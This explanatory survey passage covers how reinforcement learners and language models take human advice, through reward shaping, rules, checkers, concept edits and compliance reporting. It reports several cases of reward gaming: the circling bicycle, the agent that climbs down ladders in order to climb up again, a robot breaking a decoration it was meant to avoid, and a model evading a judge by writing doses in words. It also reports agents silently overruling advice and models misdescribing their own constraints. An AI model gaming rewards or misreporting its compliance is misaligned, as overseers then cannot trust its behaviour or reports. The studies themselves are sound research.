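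ASGRL solved all the tasks with high success rates, and all four baselines failed. One baseline learned a policy for each action in the user's plan, another gave extra reward for each landmark, and a third learned from the final reward alone. The fourth used the same landmarks and the same kind of controller as ASGRL but learned only one skill per landmark. It failed because it took the nearest key, collected one piece of wood and used up the ladder on the way down, so the variety of skills made the difference. When given complete and correct models instead, ASGRL and the single-skill and plan-following baselines succeeded every time.

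The researchers designed the gaps in these models, and each gap left a small number of distinct ways to reach a landmark. In a larger world, states can differ in many trivial ways, and skills may be rewarded for variety just because one ends with the robot facing north and another with it facing south. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also show that ASGRL works from images by grouping similar ones and treating each group as one state. Its success rate in the game was about 0.9 with this method.

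Their guarantee also fails if the user puts the steps in an impossible order. If she says the door must be open before the robot can pick up the key, no real route fits her model, and the landmarks will lead the robot to try things in the wrong order.

ASGRL assumes that a program can already detect every fact in the model, for instance with classifiers like those that PRESCA trains, and the tests didn't include detection errors. The reward for variety could make such errors worse. If the "door open" detector fires by mistake when the robot stands in a certain corner, that corner counts as a new way to open the door, and a skill can earn full reward for going there. The controller would eventually stop using that skill because it never leads to the goal, so the main harm would be a wasted skill. A missed detection could be more serious. If the detector never fires when the door is open and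 the battery is charged, no skill will earn a reward for reaching that state, which is the one the robot needs.

### Rules that lose influence over time

Imperfect rules can also guide the choice of each action directly. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses rules that other researchers learned from small tasks to speed up training on larger ones. In DoorKey, the game with a locked door and a key, one rule is to pick up a key if it matches the door's colour and the agent is carrying nothing.

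Their system, SR-DQN, uses the rules in two ways. Like many learners, the agent picks a random action with probability ε, which falls during training, and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value Q. For the random choices, SR-DQN gives weight ρ to actions that the rules suggest and 1 − ρ to the others. In DoorKey, which has five actions, a single suggested action with ρ at 0.8 has a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2), or one half, instead of one fifth. For the other choices, SR-DQN multiplies each Q by

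1 + ε · w

where w is the action's weight. When ε is 1, a suggested action's value goes up by 80 per cent and the others' by 20 per cent. When ε has fallen to 0.3, the increases are only 24 and 6 per cent, so the learned values count for more. This multiplication makes sense only if the values are positive, as they should be in games where the only reward is for finishing. If every action had a negative value, the same formula would push the agent away from the suggested one.

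Veronese and colleagues compared SR-DQN with the same learner without rules and with a version that used reward machines, running each method five times per task.

| Task | Result for SR-DQN |
|---|---|
| Office: deliver coffee and mail, or visit three rooms | highest average score at the end of training |
| DoorKey, 8-by-8 grid, one key | about the same as the others |
| DoorKey, 8-by-8 grid, two or four keys | more than twice the score of the learner without rules |
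| DoorKey, 16-by-16 grid, one or two keys | the only method with an acceptable score |
| DoorKey, 16-by-16 grid, four keys | low, like the others |

The rules added at most 5 per cent to the training time. They came from easier versions of the tasks, such as a room with one key or an office with coffee but no mail, so the results show that partly wrong or incomplete advice can still help a good deal. The results don't show that reward machines are a worse format for the same advice, because the rules suggest particular actions from the start of training, whereas extra reward from a machine has no effect until the agent happens to trigger a transition.

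SR-DQN did worse when ρ, the amount of trust placed in the rules, was 0.5 or lower, or close to 1. At 0.5, suggested and other actions have the same weight, so the rules have no effect. Close to 1, the agent follows the rules even where they are wrong. Veronese and colleagues chose 0.8 by trial, and someone with a new task and rules of unknown quality would also have to find a value by trial.

SR-DQN also needs a correct translation from the game's state into concepts. The researchers assume this is available, and they tested imperfect rules but not errors in that translation. If a detector confuses red with orange, the rule will suggest the wrong key. The agent can recover, because its learned values come from the game's real reward and their influence grows. But in DoorKey, the researchers kept ε from falling below 0.3, so the faulty suggestion would still have some influence at the end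 of training.

### "Softer" and "faster"

Some advice is about how an action is done. A user may want a household robot to walk more softly at night, but she can't write a formula for softness, and softness is a matter of degree. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a system that lets her ask for more or less of a named quality. The system shows her a clip of the robot's behaviour, she answers "softer" or "bigger steps", and it shows her a new clip.

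The developers teach the system these words beforehand, using pairs of clips marked to show which has more of the quality. A network gives each clip τ a score z(τ) for softness by adding up scores for its individual moments. Training fits the scores to the developers' orderings through the formula

P(clip 1 is softer than clip 2) = exp(z(τ₁)) / (exp(z(τ₁)) + exp(z(τ₂)))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. The system then trains a second network, a reward function that takes a target score for each quality as an extra input. This second network gives more reward to clips whose scores are closer to the targets. Training it needs no additional human labels, because the first network can score any clip.

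When the user asks for a softer walk, the system raises the target for softness and narrows it down by binary search, halving the range of possible values after each answer. The researchers call this the global method. Their local method doesn't use the scores and instead learns from pairs of clips that differ in one small but noticeable way. New words are easier to add with this method, but it moves in small steps, and the developers have to find suitable pairs.

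The tests covered nine qualities in four simulated tasks: a walking robot's step size and softness, a lifting arm's speed and unsteadiness, how sharply a car changes lanes and how close the car behind is, and the width, compression and speed of a snake's movement. For each task, the researchers picked 20 target behaviours at random and counted the rounds of feedback needed to get close to each. They compared both methods with a system that learns only from which of two clips the user prefers. The table gives the range across two versions of each method, which differ in how they represent the words. The averages include only successful trials.

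| Task | Global method | Local method | Choosing between clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 95–100% success, about 4 rounds | 90–95%, about 5 rounds | 100%, 85 choices |
| Lifting | 100%, about 3 rounds | 70–80%, 11–12 rounds | 60%, 160 choices |
| Changing lanes | 95–100%, 3–4 rounds | 70–90%, 6–7 rounds | 100%, 162 choices |
| Snake | 80–85%, 4–6 rounds | 55–60%, 4–6 rounds | 5%, no average given |

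Named qualities greatly reduce the user's work but shift part of it to the developers, who need about 200 labelled clips to teach the global method two qualities. That is more than the 85 choices a single user needed for the walking robot, so the approach saves work overall when many users share the same vocabulary. The researchers measured success with hand-written formulas for qualities such as softness, so the tests don't show whether a user and a developer would agree on which of two walks is softer.

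Both methods failed more often near the extremes, such as very soft movement. In one failure of the global method, the system raised the step-size target from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps didn't get longer, and the search got stuck. The scores were still accurate near the extremes. The failures came mainly from the second network, which has to learn a different ordering of clips for every possible target.

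A user of this system sees the result of her advice after every round, so she can notice when "softer" has also made the robot slower and ask for more speed. But her corrections can stop working if the scores put two clips in the wrong order. The binary search may then discard the half of the range that contains the walk she wanted, and she would get nearly the same walk each time she asked for a softer one.

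## How do language models take written advice?

The walking robot's user could ask only for qualities that developers had taught the system in advance, such as softness. A language model accepts any sentence, including "avoid the skull", but the sentence's effect depends on how people use it. They can put it in the prompt, use it to judge answers during training, turn it into a program that checks each answer, or adjust the model's activations for the matching concept.

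### Procedures in the prompt

Advice in a prompt becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next token, but it does not change the model's parameters. It therefore affects the output only while it stays in that text, and the model is not guaranteed to follow it. Procedures are a good test of how well models follow advice, because software can check the results and a learner who has grasped a procedure should be able to apply it to larger cases.

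*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) ran this test in Blocksworld, a standard planning task. *PlanBench* (2022) gives the Blocksworld rules in plain English. The player moves one block at a time, and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it and the player's hand is empty. The prompts with worked examples showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems required stacks of up to 20. Every block started on the table, so the player only had to keep adding the next block to the stack.

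| What the prompt added | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| Worked proofs of why a plan is valid, in a form that suits any planning task | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| A procedure for any Blocksworld problem: unstack everything, then rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% |
| A procedure for this kind of problem only | 59.3% | 24.5% |

Accuracy fell with every prompt as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples instead of learning the procedure, and that only very narrow prompts help much. The table supports the second claim less well than the first, because the general Blocksworld procedure helped GPT-4 almost as much as the narrow one and helped Claude 3 Opus more.

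Stechly and colleagues also tested models on long arithmetic expressions made of single-digit steps. The models they checked got all 118 possible steps right in isolation but still failed on long expressions. The researchers inferred that the failures didn't come from small slips adding up, so the models must not have learned the procedure. Later work makes this inference doubtful. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but without a reasoning trace, even the best open model in the test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. A model can therefore be perfect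 on single steps and still become less reliable during a long run.

If each step succeeded independently with probability p, a model would have an even chance of a flawless run up to

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer procedures. Models that write a trace before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. In a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

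Giving a model a correct procedure can fail to help it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models broke down at about the same number of disks whether or not the prompt contained the solution algorithm. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), asked instead for a short program that prints the moves. Models nearly always wrote a correct program for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. The result fits the view that the obstacle was writing out thousands of moves, though the reply calls its test preliminary, and the puzzle's solution is famous, so the models may have memorized it.

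*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each prompt gave two numbers and a list of steps, such as "S3 = S1 + S2" and "S4 = S3 − S2". Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent on 5-step procedures to 20 per cent on 95-step ones. Even Kimi K2.5, with 1.1 trillion parameters, lost more than 55 percentage points. Accuracy also fell when a step needed a result from several steps earlier.

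The test measures more than whether models follow instructions, because an answer had to match to three decimal places and some multiplication problems had results above 10¹⁹⁰. The share of outputs containing a readable answer also fell by about 25 percentage points, so in many failures the output had no readable answer. Panda and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models.

Language models have improved sharply at a related task, finding a plan themselves from rules stated in the prompt. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The prompts contained the formal rules and two worked examples from other kinds of task. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with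 half an hour per problem. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231.

In its Blocksworld traces, Gemini often unstacked everything and rebuilt from the table, the procedure Stechly and colleagues had to write out for GPT-4. (A trace is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its plan, but here the order of moves can be checked in the plan itself.) In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen to be hard for conventional planners, so the low scores of 2024 no longer describe the best models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 problems despite being given the rules.

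### Principles in training

Developers can instead use written advice to train the model, so that users don't have to repeat it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the advice is a list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the same principles to compare pairs of answers. These comparisons train a scorer, much as comparisons of clips trained the scorer for "softer", and reinforcement learning then trains the model to give answers that score well.

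The principle now affects the model's behavior through its parameters, even when the prompt doesn't include it. The model learns the principle as the judging model interpreted it. Suppose a principle forbids stating a medicine's dose without saying what age group the dose is for. If the judging model overlooks doses written out in words, training may teach the model to write doses that way.

Training on mathematics or planning can use a stricter judge, a program that checks each answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes such training as compiling the checker's signal into the model's parameters. After training, the model answers without the checker and can still be wrong. Nobody has a program that could check every answer against a principle such as "be honest".

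Principles can affect behaviour beyond the cases used in training, as in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with interrupted conversations. But a user can't tell from that result how often the model will follow any particular principle.

### A checker outside the model

A checker can also stay in place after training and examine every answer before anyone uses it. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general design of this kind. The language model writes a plan, and separate programs called critics test it against the requirements. If a critic rejects the plan, another program puts the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when every critic that checks a strict requirement accepts the plan, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

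For example, suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) sets out the formal rules of Blocksworld, along with the sort of message that VAL, a standard plan-checking program, returns when an action's precondition is false. Under those rules, a correction could go like this:

| Round | Plan from the model | Result of the check |
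|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up A, stack A on B | "Pick up A" fails because A has a block on it |
| 2 | Unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B | "Pick up A" fails because the hand is holding C |
| 3 | Unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack A on B | Every action is possible and the goal holds |

VAL finds each error by tracking which facts are true. Unstacking C makes "A is clear" true and "the hand is empty" false, so the second plan removes one obstacle and creates another. A critic could give less help by replying only "No, try again", or more help by listing every error or suggesting part of a plan.

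A user's advice can become another critic. If she says "never put C on the table", a programmer can add a test that rejects any plan containing that action. No valid plan would then exist in this example, because the player would have to keep C in the hand or put it on B, and either would prevent the player from putting A on B. The loop would run to its limit and return nothing, and the user wouldn't know whether the task was impossible or the model had failed to find a plan. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that accepted plans are correct according to the critics. Whether the loop finds a plan depends on the model's guesses.

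With VAL as the critic, the success rate in Blocksworld rose to 82 per cent within 15 rounds. It reached 70 per cent in a delivery task but only about 10 per cent in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. These results are from 2024 or earlier, and they don't isolate the value of specific error messages, because extra attempts alone improve the success rate. If a model had a one-in-three chance of being right on each independent attempt, it would have a more than 99 per cent chance of being right at least once in 15 attempts.

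The checker matters even if its messages add little, because it has to recognise the correct attempt. In earlier experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own solutions to a map-colouring type of puzzle than when it gave its first answer, because it rejected correct solutions and ended with wrong ones. A person who keeps prompting the model may supply the answer through hints if they already know it. For such cases, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) recommends asking whether the new prompts add knowledge about the problem and who certifies the final answer.

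*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) extends the design from formal puzzles to travel plans, with critics that check requirements such as the budget. It combines all the critics' feedback and adds it to the original prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with up to ten rounds, the success rate was about six times that of earlier methods. The earlier rate with GPT-3.5-Turbo was 0.7 per cent, so most plans still failed. The researchers also let a language model act as a critic of style, but the guarantee doesn't cover its judgements.

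The 2024 paper's title no longer fits what Gemini and GPT-5 can do, but its argument for using a checker has held up better. Corrêa and colleagues also checked every plan with VAL and discarded the invalid ones, because a language model may produce an invalid plan at any time.

### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck gives people a way to correct a model partway through its computation. The network first predicts a list of human concepts c from the input x, then predicts the answer y from those concepts:

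c = φ(x), y = ψ(c)

Training uses two losses. One compares the predicted concepts with labels that people supplied, and the other compares the answer with the correct answer.

Take a simplified version of the eye-disease network with two concepts, aneurysms (a) and bleeding (b), each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose the second stage computes 2a + 4b and grades the disease as moderate if the result is at least 1.5. For one photograph the network gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, for a total of 2.0. The doctor sees that the supposed aneurysm is a speck of dust and sets a to 0, so the total falls to 0.2 and the grade changes to mild. She could also lower the weight on aneurysms, which would change how the network grades every later patient. The doctor who worked with Kim and colleagues wanted to do something close to this second change.

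The correction depends on each number representing only its named concept. The loss for the answer rewards any information that improves the grade, so the network may learn to raise b slightly when it detects an aneurysm. Suppose it now gives b = 0.4 for the same photograph, which a doctor would still read as "no bleeding":

| What b represents | Total before correction | Total after setting a to 0 | Final grade |
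|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding only (b = 0.05) | 2.0 | 0.2 | Mild |
| Bleeding and traces of aneurysm (b = 0.4) | 3.4 | 1.6 | Moderate |

Researchers call this leakage. In the second row, the doctor has removed the aneurysm from the display, but information about it still reaches the answer through b. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would prevent this particular leak, but it would also discard information about how severe or uncertain a sign is.

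Bottlenecks for models that generate text or images, including Steerling-8B, also have unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues explain that an extra loss in earlier models of this type pushes the arrows for unnamed concepts toward right angles with those for named ones. This reduces overlap, but concepts whose arrows are at right angles can still be active in the same passages. Suppose that in a model like Steerling-8B, "Mediterranean cuisine" adds 1.2 to the score of the word "olive", and the unnamed concepts that usually accompany it add 0.8. Suppressing only the named concept multiplies the odds of "olive" against an unaffected word by e⁻¹·², or about 0.30. Suppressing the unnamed concepts as well would multiply the odds by e⁻², or about 0.14. Suppressing a concept that carries extra meaning can instead remove too much. If "sports" also encodes gender, suppressing it may change the people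 in a story as well as the subject.

Madsen and colleagues present such edits as the last step of a repair, after an engineer has found the concepts behind a bad output and looked up similar training passages.

Engineers can make similar edits in a model that has no bottleneck by adding a concept's direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction, for instance a concept activation vector, and α sets the strength. If they do this just before the output, a word's score changes by exactly α times the product of v and that word's stored list of numbers. Earlier in the network, later layers can strengthen or cancel the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rabbit-to-mouse edit was of this kind, and it often failed. A large α can also produce activations unlike any from training, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

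### Access, duration and guarantees

| Where the advice goes | Who can use it | How long it lasts | What guarantees compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anyone who can write to the model | While the text remains in the conversation | Nothing |
| Training | The developer, or someone able to train a copy | Across conversations, until further training changes it | Nothing, though training can make compliance more likely |
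| Outside checker | Anyone who can write or obtain a suitable test | While every answer has to pass the test | The test, if its rules are right |
| Named concept | Someone with access to the activations | While the software applies the edit | The number certainly changes, but the behaviour may not |

Most users of a commercial model can write prompts but can't train the model or edit its activations. They can also add a checker if a program can test whether the output follows their advice. A program can easily test "spend less than 900 dollars", but "choose somewhere relaxing" needs a judge, who may be wrong.

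A travel company could combine several of these methods. It could put the customer's budget in the prompt, so the first plan is more likely to be affordable, and have a program add up the prices before the customer sees anything. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that plans that pass such checks also make better training data. Training on them could mean fewer rejected plans, but the company would still need to add up the prices.

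## What if the advice is wrong, and can the adviser see whether it was followed?

A program that adds up prices can confirm that a trip costs less than 900 dollars, but not that 900 dollars was a sensible limit. Advice can fail in three ways. It can be mistaken, as when someone sends a robot to a coffee machine that has moved. It can be incomplete, like the plan that mentioned a key but left out that only the red one opened the door. Or it can be sound, but the system misapplies it because a concept is badly grounded, as when a robot told to avoid decorations breaks one that its detector missed.

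A learner should be able to overrule mistaken advice and fill the gaps in incomplete advice. If the system has misread sound advice, overruling it doesn't help, and somebody has to repair the detector instead. A user who sees only that the robot has done badly can't tell which remedy she needs.

### Advice that binds and advice that yields

Hard advice, such as a shield, removes choices. If the adviser wrongly bans the only corridor to the coffee, the robot never enters the corridor and so can never discover that it is safe.

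Soft advice influences the learner, but experience can override it. It can be extra reward, a higher starting estimate for some action, or a suggestion about what to try next. In the simplest version that Najar and Chetouani describe, the advice affects only which actions the learner tries, and the learner learns from what happens.

Extra reward meant to speed up learning can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four places leading to a goal. Each move between places earns −1, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. Future rewards count in full. The designer then adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. After 101 round trips the agent has collected more than the goal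 is worth, and it can carry on for ever, so its best policy is never to reach the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

### Rewards that cancel out

Taking back the bonus when the agent retreats fixes the problem. Suppose the four places have the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the change in value is added to the reward for each move. A move forward still gains 3, but a move back now loses 3, so the total reward for a round trip is −2, as it was before anyone added advice.

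Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. The adviser gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a path of T moves, from state s₀ to state s_T, the discounted extras add up to

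[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took.

Suppose a robot has to deliver coffee to an office for a reward of 10, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. It can go through the corridor, or through the storeroom and then the hall. The adviser mistakenly believes the storeroom is almost next to the office, so it gives the storeroom a potential of 10. It gives the start 2, the corridor 5, the hall 1 and the office 0.

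| Route | Move | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | start to corridor | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Direct | corridor to office | 0 − 5 = −5 | −4.5 |
| Detour | start to storeroom | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Detour | storeroom to hall | 0.9 × 1 − 10 = −9.1 | −8.19 |
| Detour | hall to office | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.81 |

The extras add up to −2 on both routes. Without advice, the direct route is worth 9 and the detour 8.1. With advice, they are worth 7 and 6.1, so the direct route is still better by 0.9. If the adviser had given only the positive extras, the detour would have been worth 15.1 and the direct route 11.5.

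The same reasoning applies from any state onwards. The potential lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't change which action is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other form of addition is safe in every task, though others may be safe in particular ones.

Mistaken advice of this kind can therefore delay learning but can't change the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. A learner that gets these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets none but starts with the potentials as its estimates of value. The bad tip about the storeroom therefore acts as a bad first guess that experience corrects.

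In tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if the final potential doesn't depend on what the agent did, so designers usually set it to 0. If a fall down the stairs ended the episode in a state with a potential of 10, the robot would collect a bonus for falling. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, so a developer who stops training early may get a robot that still heads for the storeroom. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that large neural networks add further complications. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential doesn't change what the agent should do, but experimenters have found that it measurably changes how well such networks learn.

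The guarantee also limits what an adviser can achieve. Some advice, such as "the coffee is on the left", is a tip about how to do the task, but "stay out of the storage area" may be a preference that the task's reward doesn't include. If the best route runs through the storage area, potentials can't keep the agent out of it for good, because they leave the best route unchanged. An adviser who wants the preference obeyed anyway has to give up the protection against bad advice. This is why PRESCA, the system that learned the concept "in storage area", used a plain penalty.

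### When advice doesn't fit the formula

Most people would rather say "moving right or down is good", which rewards an action directly, than specify a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method that learns a potential from any such advice while the agent trains. They claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as the learned potential started at zero.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this claim is false. The potential in this method depends on the action as well as the state, so the remainder after cancelling can differ between actions. Starting the potential at zero removes that remainder only at the first step. On a grid of four squares, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent never settled on the best route. After Behboudian and colleagues corrected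 the formula, the agent found the best route despite the bad advice, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with no advice.

Their own method, PIES, does not change the task's reward. The agent learns one set of values from the task and another from the advice, and acts on a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the agent relies only on what it has learned from the task. On the small grid, PIES found the best route with both good and bad advisers. In two larger tasks, good advice sped up learning.

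However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice. The bad adviser's influence lasted 5 episodes and the good adviser's lasted 50. A real user doesn't know in advance whether her advice is good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this by having the agent learn how much weight to give the advice.

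### Asking only when unsure

An agent can also limit the damage from poor advice by asking for less of it. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, present RAEL, a system that chooses when to consult a person. After each round of training, RAEL plays some test games and computes the entropy of its policy in every state it visits:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

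where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. With two actions, entropy is 0.69 if the agent would pick either with equal probability, and 0.06 if it would pick one of them 99 per cent of the time. RAEL shows the person the state with the highest entropy and asks what to do there. It may ask three questions in the Atari game Kangaroo, and five in Seaquest or in a block-stacking task.

The expert names one or more actions and can add the facts that justify them. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine may be low on oxygen with two divers nearby. If the expert advises "move up" and marks only "oxygen low" as relevant, the advice also applies when there are no divers.

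RAEL follows stored advice only some of the time. At each step it draws a random number between 0 and 1 to decide whether to explore, follow advice, or take the action with the highest estimated value. If it explores on draws below 0.1 and follows advice on draws from 0.1 to 0.6, it follows the advice half the time in situations the advice covers.

Golivand and colleagues call this a soft constraint, but another part of the method makes it stricter than that suggests. Whenever the agent takes an advised action, RAEL records a value for it that is at least slightly above the best alternative. If experience suggests that "move up" is worth 2 and another action is worth 5, RAEL still records just over 5 for "move up" in the training data. The agent can try other actions, but it can't easily learn that the advice was bad.

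When the researchers gave a Kangaroo agent the harmless-looking rule "on a ladder, go up" before training, inflated values led it to climb down ladders so that it could climb up them again, much like the circling bicycle.

Advice on request worked better. GPT-5 wrote a list of rules a good player should satisfy, and the researchers measured how many each trained agent satisfied.

| Game | No advice | Advised action only | Action and relevant facts |
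|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, with a monkey as the threat | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Seaquest, simplified | 21% | 44% | 75% |

Kangaroo's list has only four rules, so each is worth 25 points. The games were much easier than the originals, without Kangaroo's thrown coconuts or Seaquest's missiles. The experiments didn't include an expert who gave wrong answers, and Golivand and colleagues leave the adviser's reliability to future work. RAEL queries the expert only where its policy is undecided, so an agent that is confidently wrong will not query the expert.

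### Reporting which advice was used

An agent that can overrule its adviser may do so without anyone noticing. If the agent succeeds, the adviser will probably credit her advice and expect the agent to follow it elsewhere. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati, 2022) calls this problem advice-conformance verification and argues that agents should report how far they used the advice and which parts they rejected.

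Their report consists of two preference trees, one for the person and one for the agent. To build hers, the person sees pairs of images and picks the state she prefers in each. She then compares the winners, as in a knockout tournament, until one state is left. Suppose she prefers standing to crouching, leaning to lying, and then standing to leaning. Her tree has standing at the top, crouching and leaning below it, and lying below leaning.

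The program turns each state's place in the tree into a reward F(s), and gives states outside the tree a reward based on similar images. The agent then trains on

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + z(s) · F(s)

where R is the task's own reward and z(s) is the weight the advice gets in state s. The agent learns z during training, using an earlier method that adjusts these weights to improve performance on the task. To build the agent's tree, the program repeats the tournament with the same opening pairs, but the state with the higher R̂ wins. Where the two trees differ, the agent has departed from the advice.

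Verma and colleagues tested this on Humanoid, a simulated body that earns reward for walking. In the good-advice case, F was identical to the task's reward. The learned weights were roughly constant, and the agent's tree matched the person's. In the bad-advice case, the person preferred the body to stand upright, which doesn't help it walk. The agent still scored close to the best possible, so the person couldn't tell from the score that it had rejected the advice, but could tell from its tree, which ranked bent postures above straight ones.

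The researchers showed the two trees from the bad-advice case to 20 people, who all recognised that the trees expressed different preferences. The researchers then told them that the first tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether the second favoured a bent one. 85 per cent agreed, but the question was leading. Nobody saw a pair of matching trees either, so the study doesn't show whether people would also report differences that weren't there.

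In the good-advice case, where F equals R, an agent that ignores the advice completely (z = 0) trains on R alone and produces the same tree. A match therefore shows that the advice agrees with the agent's reward, but not that the agent used the advice.

### Can the report be trusted?

A preference tree describes the reward the agent trained on, but the agent's behaviour may not match that reward. The office robot took the shortcut across a decoration despite a bonus for leaving the decorations intact. Its tree would still match its user's preferences, because its reward ranked a delivery that left the decorations intact above one that damaged them.

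Counting broken decorations in recordings of the robot would reveal that the advice was misread, unless the count used the same faulty detector as the training. Catching misread advice requires a check that doesn't share the system's grounding, such as a person watching some of the recordings.

Recent evidence gives little reason to rely on a language model's own account of whether it follows a rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), further training taught a model to keep certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for listing its own constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some access to what it did, since its statements predicted which ingredients it avoided better than a classifier trained on its activations did. The paper also notes that compliance is hard to measure, because a dish may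 lack an ingredient either due to the rule or because it never called for that ingredient.

Models also describe their general tendencies poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their behaviour in a described situation with their actual behaviour. The correlation was only 0.04, and the predictions understated harmful behaviour. Asking which of two situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. Asking about AI assistants in general gave a correlation of 0.16, so much of the information in these answers may not be specific to the model being asked.

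Irrelevant wording can also change a report. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a tool's description implied that using it would relieve strain, and models then reported feeling better. Two of them, Gemini and Grok, still did so when told to ignore that wording and report only on the results of the task.

Measuring compliance from a model's choices is safer. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) does this with tests that separate following instructions from maximising a payoff. A model scores 1 if it follows every instruction regardless of the payoff, and 0 if it pursues the payoff regardless of the instructions. Models of similar size and ability behaved differently, which suggests compliance depends on how developers designed them. More than half showed compliance, which the paper warns also makes them exploitable. A model that scores 1 treats every instruction as hard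 advice, so it will follow a mistaken instruction as readily as a sound one.
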